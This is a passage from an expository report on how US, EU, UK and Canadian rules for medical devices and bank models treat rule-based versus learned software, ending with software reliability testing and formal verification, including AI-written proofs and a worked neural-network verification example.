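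*FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a commentary from the liability insurer Medmarc, suggests that the earlier guidance was harder on learned systems. That guidance called for a fuller account of how developers built the algorithm, which may have been difficult to give for machine learning. Developers can now describe their "general approach" instead.

That change makes the test more even-handed, partly by making it less demanding. A label could accurately describe a neural network trained on 100,000 cases without explaining why the network recommended a biopsy for a particular patient. The FDA still thinks doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. The more weight the agency gives to such explanations, the more the test will favour written rules and simple models.

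But written rules don't pass automatically, because the FDA also recommends that the label describe the studies that validated the recommendations. If the cardiologists who awarded points for smoking never tested their score on patients, their company would have little to write there, and a company with a well-tested regression would have more.

The review test makes no difference for many learned systems, because they fail the first criterion. Machine learning is especially useful for reading scans and heart traces, and most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised are in fields that rely on them. Such a program would stay under device law even if it explained its output perfectly. The first criterion therefore keeps many learned systems under device law, although it doesn't mention machine learning, and it does the same for any hand-written program that measures a tumour or counts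 heartbeats.

The guidance has been contentious for other reasons. The law firm Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute and was holding back useful software. The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction three weeks later. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental.

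### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Once software is a device, the FDA considers whether it uses AI. The agency originally did so because it judges a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change a device significantly generally has to apply again. This works for a surgical suture but is a poor fit for software that developers want to retrain every few months.

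In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time, and doesn't change with use. Lookup tables, decision trees and complex classifiers could all be locked. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. Nearly all the AI devices the agency had authorised by then were locked.

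A locked algorithm is therefore both deterministic and frozen, and a frozen chatbot that picks its words partly at random is neither locked nor adaptive in the FDA's sense. This distinction also differs from the one between rule-based and learned systems, since a locked neural network and a hand-written lookup table both count as locked.

The paper's main proposal was the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker includes this plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

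### How a change plan works

Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section doesn't mention AI, so an idea the FDA had developed for machine learning became law for devices in general. The idea also had precedents outside software. Since 2017, the FDA has generally let makers extend a product's expiry date without a new application if they use the test method it has already reviewed (FDA, 2024).

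Section 515C has two safeguards. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't sell an inadequate product on the promise of improving it. And a company that wants to show its own product is equivalent to the device must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise one product could change a little under its plan, a competitor could match the changed version and then make further changes, and the FDA would never have compared the latest product with one it had reviewed.

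In August 2024 the FDA issued draft guidance on plans for future changes to all devices. A plan has three parts: a description of a few specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. One of the agency's examples is a phone app that assesses the risk of moderate to severe sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep. The plan might allow the maker to change the algorithm to reduce false alarms, using real-world data.

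Suppose the app raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy users. The plan could require the changed version to cut this rate to below 15 per cent in a test on 1,000 new users and still detect at least 90 per cent of true cases. If it passes, the maker can release it and update the label; otherwise, the maker has to record the failure and keep the old version. The maker isn't free to extend the app to mild sleep apnoea or add a different type of input, since the FDA regards both changes as generally unsuitable for a plan.

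This procedure is the same however the maker reduces the false alarms, whether by retraining a neural network or by raising a threshold from 15 breathing pauses an hour to 17. The FDA's other examples include a pacemaker, a potassium test and a polyethylene suture. The suture's maker could plan to add a dye or change the sterilisation method.

Nevertheless, the FDA has separate guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI. In August 2025, it issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced one from December 2024. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the draft had focused on machine learning and that the FDA widened the final text to AI more generally.

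The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, took the broader approach of covering all medical device software in its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). McCarty (2025) reported in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* that the draft overlapped awkwardly with the FDA's separate policies.

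### Which expectations are specific to learning?

Most of what regulators want in a change plan would suit any software that its maker updates often. The IMDRF asks makers to set acceptance criteria in advance, consider how changes might interact, track versions, tell users what has changed and monitor results afterwards. A team that edits hand-written rules every month needs to do all of this too.

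Some expectations concern adaptive systems, which can be hand-written code as well as learned models. The IMDRF suggests that plans specify whether the software makes changes automatically or a person has to approve them, and whether every hospital receives the same version. Automatic changes need stricter limits because nobody reviews each new version before patients depend on it.

Monitoring for declining performance is relevant to rule-based software as well as learned models. A model trained on one hospital's patients may do worse when the population changes or the hospital buys a new scanner, and a threshold that doctors chose by hand can go out of date for the same reasons.

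Learning does add expectations about data and updates. As in aviation, developers have to show that the training data are representative and separate from the test data. They also have to test the whole model again after retraining, because retraining can alter every weight in a network, including those that affect patients the update wasn't meant to help. By contrast, if a programmer changes one threshold, a reviewer can usually work out which patients it affects.

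Repeated testing makes it more likely that an update will pass by luck. Suppose an update that brings no real improvement has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test. If a company tries ten such updates on ten independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The same applies to hand-adjusted thresholds, but learned models make repeated attempts easier because a company can retrain one ten times in an afternoon. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires stronger evidence as they accumulate.

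The FDA's broadest document on AI devices is a January 2025 draft about managing them throughout their life. Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* said it would be the first to bring together recommendations on the design, development, maintenance and documentation of these devices. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to describe the model, where their data came from and how well the model performs in different groups of patients. The draft also covers usability, cybersecurity and monitoring, which matter for other software too.

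The draft is not yet final. In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put it on the lower-priority list and general guidance on change plans on the top list. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing the AI draft had become a top priority for the fiscal year that had just begun.

All this guidance requires the FDA to define AI, and a hand-written expert system could be as hard to classify here as under the EU AI Act. But misclassification matters less here, as it does under the EU's Machinery Regulation. A misclassified medical device still has to satisfy device law, and FDA reviewers can ask for any missing information about data and models.

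People disagree over whether device law is sufficient for AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024 the GAO recommended that the FDA identify and tell Congress what changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress has since required the agency to assess its powers to monitor these devices after they go into use. Others think the existing powers are flexible enough.

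Generative AI may add another layer of rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which it thinks may pose risks that traditional software and other AI devices don't. The agency still proposes to assess risk by function. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper uses two scales, how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The business group supports this approach but wants the FDA to leave out tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device.

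### Europe's two layers

The EU also starts with function. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Rule 11 of the regulation then assigns a class according to the decisions that the software informs:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm to health | III |
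| Informs decisions that could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs other diagnosis or treatment decisions | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess software in class IIa or above. For most class I software, the maker can declare compliance itself.

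Rule 11 has no counterpart to the American review test. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, even if it shows the doctor all its sources and she has plenty of time to review them. The two systems also differ on software that checks prescriptions, which programmers can build from a published list of drug interactions without machine learning. The FDA's examples of software outside device law include alerts about known drug interactions, provided that the doctor can review the basis for them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, under the previous law, that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

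Makers usually follow the international standard IEC 62304 to show that they have developed software properly. This standard also applies whether or not the software was learned from data. It describes how to plan, specify, design, test, release and maintain medical software. As in aviation, the amount of work depends on the consequences of failure. Software is in class A if a failure can't cause injury, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Only class C software needs a detailed design for each unit.

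A learned model fits into IEC 62304 more easily than into DO-178C. The medical standard links requirements to tests and risk controls, but it doesn't set structural coverage targets like those in aviation. A developer can treat a neural network as one component, require it to detect at least 90 per cent of tumours and test whether it does. This may partly explain why medical regulators have authorised so many learned systems while aviation authorities have barely started. It also means the standard gives little help with judging the training data, a gap that AI-specific rules are meant to fill.

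The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess the product. The class that Rule 11 assigns therefore largely determines whether an AI device will be subject to these duties, which apply from August 2028. The notified body can check both sets of requirements in one assessment, and the maker can combine the paperwork.

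| Program | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts from a published list | outside device law if the doctor can review the basis | device law |
| Sepsis alarm with hand-written thresholds | device law | device law |
| Sepsis alarm with a learned model | device law and AI guidance | device law and the AI Act |

The extra rules for AI mostly apply to learned systems, though some expert systems may count as AI too. The maker of the hand-written sepsis alarm does not have to follow the AI Act but still has to show that the alarm is safe and works as intended.

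Classifying a product as AI has greater legal consequences in the EU than in the US. The FDA's AI guidance consists of recommendations, while breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines. A European maker therefore has more reason to argue that its expert system isn't AI.

The AI Act has its own version of the change plan. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act. This provision covers only AI systems that keep learning, whereas the American one is also open to makers of other devices, such as sutures.

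## The case for a different dividing line: bank model guidance

US bank supervisors divide software by whether it produces estimates that could turn out to be wrong, such as a borrower's chance of default. They want someone to check the reasoning behind such estimates and compare them with what later happens. They mostly leave programs that only carry out fixed instructions to the bank's ordinary software controls.

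Suppose a bank runs two programs that people wrote. One adds up each customer's cash deposits and prepares a report when they exceed $10,000 in a day, as US law requires. The other forecasts losses in a recession, using an economist's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of unemployment adds 0.4 points to the default rate. The first program can go wrong if a programmer misreads the law or makes a coding mistake. The second can be coded perfectly and still give bad forecasts, because nobody knows the true effect of unemployment on defaults. On this view, the economist's formula belongs with the scorecard and the tree ensemble, regardless of who or what set the logic.

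The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, first set out this approach in full in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

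### Wrong models and misused models

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter warned banks about decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". The economist's formula is incorrect if the real effect of unemployment is 0.7 points rather than 0.4. A correct model can still cause losses if the bank uses it for the wrong purpose. The scorecard, for example, was fitted to people who wanted a loan secured on their house. If the bank used the unchanged scorecard to approve unsecured credit cards, the same score might go with a much higher risk of default.

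The 2026 guidance asks banks to judge how much scrutiny each model needs. A model carries more inherent risk if it is complex, relies on many assumptions or uses poor data. Its materiality depends on what the bank uses it for and how much business it affects. A short formula that sets reserves for a $5 billion mortgage book may therefore need more checking than a neural network that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. Banks should also consider models together, because several may rely on the same house price forecast and fail at the same time.

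Bank model guidance uses a narrower idea of risk than laws on automated decisions do. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples include losses and errors in financial statements. The guidance mainly protects the bank, and other laws protect loan applicants. A scorecard that refuses too many good applicants costs the bank some interest, but it may harm an applicant far more.

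### Checking a forecast of 2 per cent

Suppose the bank uses its scorecard to forecast that 2 per cent of 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year.

The first control is development evidence. The developers state what the model is for, explain their choice of data and methods, and test the model on cases they didn't use to fit it. They might fit it to loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024 to see whether it still works when conditions have changed a little. The credit committee could also record why it chose 60 per cent as its debt limit and test the limit on old loans. For the $10,000 cash report, the bank needs no evidence beyond the law and a record that the code follows it.

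Reviewers then assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. A reviewer who saw that the scorecard gave people more points for dropping a second borrower would ask why. Such a problem is harder to spot in an ensemble of 10,000 trees, so the guidance allows other methods, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model. The bank could run the ensemble and the scorecard on the same applicants and investigate the cases where the results differ most. The committee's rule also needs a conceptual review, to check whether card debt is a good sign of trouble.

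The third control is independent validation. The reviewers need to understand the model, be independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance calls this "effective challenge". They normally finish the review before the bank first uses the model, although an urgent business need may justify earlier, limited use. The 2026 text treats the quality of the review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation chart. Independent review is useful for any program, but checking a program that applies a fixed legal rule takes a lawyer and a tester, and involves little work for a statistician.

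After a year, the bank compares the forecast with the outcome. It expected 200 defaults and got 300, which is 3 per cent. If defaults were independent of each other, chance would typically move the total by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 14,

so an excess of 100 is about seven times the usual variation. With only 500 borrowers, the same percentages would mean 15 defaults instead of 10, and a correct model would produce a result at least that bad about 8 per cent of the time. Real defaults aren't independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. The validators therefore have to work out whether the model was wrong from the start or the economy changed.

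If the average loan was $20,000 and the bank lost 60 per cent of it in each default, the bank expected to lose $2.4 million but lost $3.6 million. It may have charged too little interest or set aside too little money to cover the difference.

The right repair depends on where the extra defaults came from. If they are spread evenly, the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly, but its default forecasts are too low for all of them. Each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so taking about 12 points off everyone's score would raise the forecast default rate to 3 per cent. If most of the extra defaults came from people with irregular incomes, the bank needs to rebuild the model.

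The committee's rule made no forecast, so an observed rate of 3 per cent can't prove it wrong. It would still be sensible for the bank to check the committee's judgement by asking whether it is willing to accept 3 per cent, and whether borrowers just below the debt limit default much more often than the rest. The guidance makes a similar point about models that rely heavily on expert judgement, for which comparing outputs with outcomes helps to show how good the judgement was. The cash report can't be checked this way, because a deposit of $10,400 is more than $10,000 regardless of what happens later.

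The last control is monitoring, which repeats these comparisons as products, customers and markets change. If the forecast drifts away from the outcomes, the bank can add a manual adjustment, called an overlay, while it repairs the model. The committee's limit can go out of date in the same way, so it makes sense to monitor it too. For the cash report, monitoring means watching for changes in the law and checking that the deposit data still arrive.

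Most of these controls therefore suit the committee's rule but not the cash report, even though people wrote both. Only the rule depends on a prediction, in this case about who will repay.

### From the 2011 definition to the 2026 one

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition also covered methods whose inputs came wholly from expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The economist's formula easily fitted this definition.

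In SR 26-2, a model has to be a "complex quantitative method". The definition mentions only theories, not techniques and assumptions, and mathematical theories are no longer on the list. It also no longer mentions inputs based on judgement. It now excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. It also now excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software", provided that no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use.

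The agencies don't give a specific reason for leaving out deterministic rules. They attribute the revision to their experience as supervisors, comments from the industry and advances in modelling, and they want banks to focus on the models that carry the most risk. The exclusion also follows from the purpose of the controls, because banks can't back-test a program that makes no forecast. Listing every such program as a model would take up staff time without uncovering errors.

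The condition about theory matters most. All three of the bank's lending programs are deterministic, but the scorecard and the ensemble still count as models because they rest on statistical theory. The guidance therefore avoids the common mistake of treating "deterministic" as the opposite of "learned".

The guidance is less clear about borderline cases. Once the analysts have fitted the scorecard, using it means adding up 16 numbers, which a bank could call simple arithmetic. The better answer is that the numbers are statistical estimates, but the guidance doesn't make this explicit. (The EU has had a similar argument over whether the AI Act covers credit scoring by regression.) The economist's one-line formula could now fall outside the guidance because it isn't complex, though it is as uncertain as before.

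Whether the guidance covers the committee's rule depends on why the committee chose 60 per cent. If it studied past defaults, a statistical theory arguably underpins the design. If it copied a competitor, there may be no theory, in which case the guidance excludes the rule. The rule's use could still bring it under the guidance. If the finance department assumes that everyone who passes the rule has a 2 per cent chance of default, the rule has become part of a forecast, which someone ought to test.

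The new guidance is also less strict than these details suggest. It is expected to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks won't face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

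Programs that aren't models still have to go through a bank's software controls. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, explains in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks govern models, software and purchased services separately. IT departments usually oversee software throughout its development. A faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 showed how much this oversight matters. But it mostly checks that software works as specified, not whether 60 per cent is the right debt limit.

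### Why generative AI is outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers other AI models but leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as making a payment. The agencies say they left these out because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

This exclusion doesn't follow from the idea that uncertain estimates need checking, because a language model rests on statistics and its answers are often less certain than a scorecard's. Hsu's essay explains the difficulty better. A valuation model does one job, while users can ask a language model for almost anything, and it may give inconsistent or false answers. He argues that standard validation can't be applied to such a system and that banks should use evaluations designed for it. The bank could check its default forecast after a year against the number of borrowers who had defaulted, but it has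 no comparable figure for checking a memo that summarises a customer's complaint.

Hsu also warns against forcing a new technology into an old category. Before 2008, investors and regulators treated very different securities as equally safe because they all had AAA ratings. ChatGPT calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software, and reaches most banks as a service from another company. A bank that checked it only as a model could overlook what it can do and how much the bank depends on its supplier. Hsu describes three ways to respond: fit AI into the existing frameworks, combine those frameworks for each use, or build a separate one for AI. He doesn't yet think any of them is best for every bank.

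Others would have preferred to keep the old framework until there was a new one. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must resolve many of their concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, had asked for the 2011 guidance to be clarified, but CBA (2025) still called it an effective foundation for managing model risk as banks adopted AI.

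Generative AI is still supervised, though. SR 26-2 tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. The federal agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers, and in November they extended the public comment period on a draft (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

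The most detailed response so far is the OCC's (2026) framework for examiners, issued on 4 November. It uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners may look at what a system is allowed to do, whether a person must approve its actions, and how the bank would stop it and recover if it failed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks but shows what examiners may ask about.

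The OCC suggests grading these systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them, and how closely people monitor them, rather than by whether they make estimates. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 might exclude that agent because it isn't based on a theory. The OCC's newer document partly makes up for this weakness in the guidance, at least for programs that a bank counts as AI.

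In April, the agencies also promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. It doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. The agencies had asked similar questions about AI in March 2021. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general has urged Congress to do more about the threat AI poses to the financial system.

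### Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model is close to the American one of 2011, but it also covers models whose outputs aren't numbers, such as one that sorts customers into "suspicious" and "not suspicious".

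SS1/23 also covers deterministic methods that don't count as models, such as decision rules. If such a method is complex and has a material effect on business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model controls. This is more useful than simply excluding these methods, because a bank could compare the outcomes of a complicated set of lending rules with what the committee expected, without having to classify the rules as a statistical model. However, SS1/23 leaves the bank to decide what is material and complex.

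Canada's banking and insurance supervisor goes further in Guideline E-23, published in final form in September 2025 and effective in May 2027. Its definition of a model covers theoretical, empirical and judgemental assumptions as well as statistical techniques, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The committee's rule could count as a model, since it turns a judgement about card debt into a decision. The supervisor expects institutions to rate each model's risk and match their controls to the rating, so a wide definition need not require full validation of every small rule.

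| Guidance | What counts as a model | Hand-written deterministic rules | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 (SR 11-7) | a quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | no specific exclusion | no specific exclusion |
| US, 2026 (SR 26-2) | a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them | outside the guidance |
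| UK (SS1/23) | a quantitative method, whose output need not be a number | if complex and material, consider the relevant controls | no specific exclusion |
| Canada (E-23) | theory, data, judgement or statistics used to turn inputs into results | covered if they rest on such assumptions | no specific exclusion |

### Money-laundering alerts

The rules that banks use to detect money laundering are a good test of all these definitions. Criminals know that banks report cash deposits over $10,000, so some split a large sum into smaller deposits. Suppose a bank's program raises an alert when a customer makes at least three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within two weeks. An investigator looks at each alert and decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

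In one year the rule raises 1,000 alerts, and 20 of them lead to reports. Analysts run the year's transactions through the program again with a threshold of four deposits. It raises 400 alerts, which include 18 of the 20 reported cases. The bank could avoid 600 investigations by using this threshold, but it would miss two cases.

To find out what the original rule missed, the analysts also investigate a random 200 of the 3,000 customers who made exactly two such deposits, and one looks suspicious. That suggests about 15 in the whole group, but because the estimate is based on a single case, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 80.

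If the bank raises the threshold to four, the program will still be a single written condition, but its classification may depend on how the bank chose that number. If a computer searched for the threshold that worked best on past cases, the program is a learned system because fitting set part of its logic. If an analyst looked at the same results and typed in "four", the program is arguably still rule-based. If an AI agent proposed new alert rules and bank staff approved each one, it would be even harder to say who wrote them.

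Asking about uncertainty works better here. However the bank chose the threshold of four, it is relying on an estimate that this threshold will catch nearly all the cases that matter. Someone should check the estimate and keep checking it, because criminals can switch to deposits of $7,000. The number of alerts would then fall even if the amount of money laundering stayed the same.

Under the wording of SR 26-2, the answer is less certain. The choice of four is based on statistical analysis, so the exclusion for rule-based processes shouldn't apply. But the program still has to meet the main definition, and a yes-or-no alert is hard to describe as a quantitative estimate. A single condition isn't complex either. In a 2021 statement on models in systems for detecting money laundering, the agencies accepted that a simple tool for flagging transactions above a set value might not be a model.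 They withdrew that statement in April 2026, so banks now have to work from the general definition.

That definition also gives banks an incentive not to test their rules. A bank that guessed "three" and never checked its data has the best claim that no theory underpins its rule, and so that it should be left alone. Yet it has made the same kind of prediction about its customers as the bank that tuned its threshold, and has done less to find out whether the prediction is true. A supervisor could fix this by asking whether a rule depends on an uncertain prediction, even if nobody at the bank wrote the prediction down. SS1/23 allows for this when a set of rules is complex and material. A single threshold would probably not count as complex, but a system of 200 thresholds, each affecting which customers the others catch, probably would.

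## Whether rule-based software is easier to verify

A bank can test a forecast that 2 per cent of its loans will default by waiting a year and counting, but an aircraft maker can't wait to see whether its software fails once in a billion hours. It needs another reason to trust the software. The argument for regulating rule-based and learned systems differently depends heavily on the claim that engineers can find that reason by examining logic that people wrote, but not by examining a learned model.

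### What testing can't show

Testing alone won't give developers reason to believe that either kind of software meets that failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident, they would need the three billion failure-free hours calculated earlier, or about 342,000 years on a single unit. Even 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a century. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the developers then corrected the fault, they would have a new program with no test record.

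In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers with one unit would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli then examine ways around this problem.

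One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already removed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input dropped from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 repairs, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone to appear.

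Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and have the system take a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Perhaps the programmers all found the same cases difficult. To learn how rare joint failures are in a very reliable system, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

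Butler and Finelli don't discuss learned systems, but their argument doesn't depend on whether people wrote a program's logic or it was learned from data. They conclude that no experiment can show which design method produces software that fails only once in a billion hours, so engineers have to choose between methods by extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". Confidence in critical software therefore has to come partly from how people built it. This favours rule-based systems, because reviewers can read the requirements and the code. But the reviews are limited evidence, since nobody can test whether they reduce failures to that rate.

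Most software has less demanding reliability targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that developers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful and argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

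The bank's lending programs are good candidates for this kind of testing. To show that one of them errs less than once in 100,000 applications, testers need about 300,000 correct answers in a row, and a computer can process that many applications in hours. But the testers also have to know the correct answers. A second program can supply them if an error only means that the code departs from the committee's rule or from the fitted trees. If an error means lending to someone who won't repay, nobody will know the correct answers for any of the three programs until the loans end.

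### What a proof adds

*Formal verification* is the most rigorous kind of nonexperimental reasoning. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement on every possible input, including untested ones.

Suppose a program totals a customer's deposits by starting at zero and adding them one at a time. The final total must equal the sum of the list. To prove that it does, an engineer looks for a statement that stays true throughout. Here, the statement is that after *k* deposits the total equals the sum of the first *k*. This is true at the start, when both are zero. If it is true after *k* deposits, adding the next one makes it true after *k* + 1. So it is still true at the end, however long the list is.

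Attempting a proof can also expose a fault that testers would probably miss. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. A total in cents would pass that limit at about $21.5 million and might turn negative. The proof's step from *k* to *k* + 1 therefore fails, and the engineer has to cap the deposits or store the total in more bits.

Until recently, rule-based software was often verifiable only in principle, because few developers could afford to verify it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine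 instructions, are eight times as long as the program itself.

AI has sharply reduced the effort of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company's language model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers, working with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal requirements, and that Claude then had to prove that the code met them.

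EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each proof shows the compiled program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testers could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET, with some 600,000 lines for one program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

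Nobody has to trust the learned system that wrote these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes produces nonsense. He would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handcrafted code with its "artisanal bugs". If he is right, a proof about the finished code makes it much less important whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

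### What a proof leaves out

The 123-library proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and most computers don't use RISC-V. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) already reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a far more common type of processor.

Verification also needs a precise statement of what the software should do, which is a more lasting limit. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents every time and still never crash. Claude proved that one such library, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, follows a published specification of the file format, but most software has no document that precise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs breaking the implicit rules for how code should work rarely trigger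 the failures that automated tools look for. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice doesn't crash, so verification can catch the error only if someone has decided, and written down, that each code works once.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, now that AI does much of the proving, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the new tools but doesn't feel much more confident when he hears that a system has been formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs.

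Engineers can now prove a good deal about hand-written code, at least when they can state the requirement. Proofs about learned models also need a stated requirement, and they are harder to produce.

### Proofs about neural networks

A frozen network is a fixed formula, so mathematicians can reason about it as they would about any other. Take a tiny network with one input and two units:

output = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*).

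The requirement is that the output is at most 1 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, meaning an *x* in that range with an output above 1. If none exists, the requirement holds.

Without the two "max" terms, the search would involve only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. The tool can remove a "max" by assuming that the unit is either active and passes on its sum, or inactive and passes on zero. Two units give four cases. When the first is active and the second inactive, *x* is positive or zero and the output equals *x*, which can't exceed 1. When the first is inactive and the second active, the output is negative or zero. The other two cases are possible only if *x* is exactly zero, which makes the output zero. None of the four cases contains a counterexample, so the requirement holds for infinitely many inputs.

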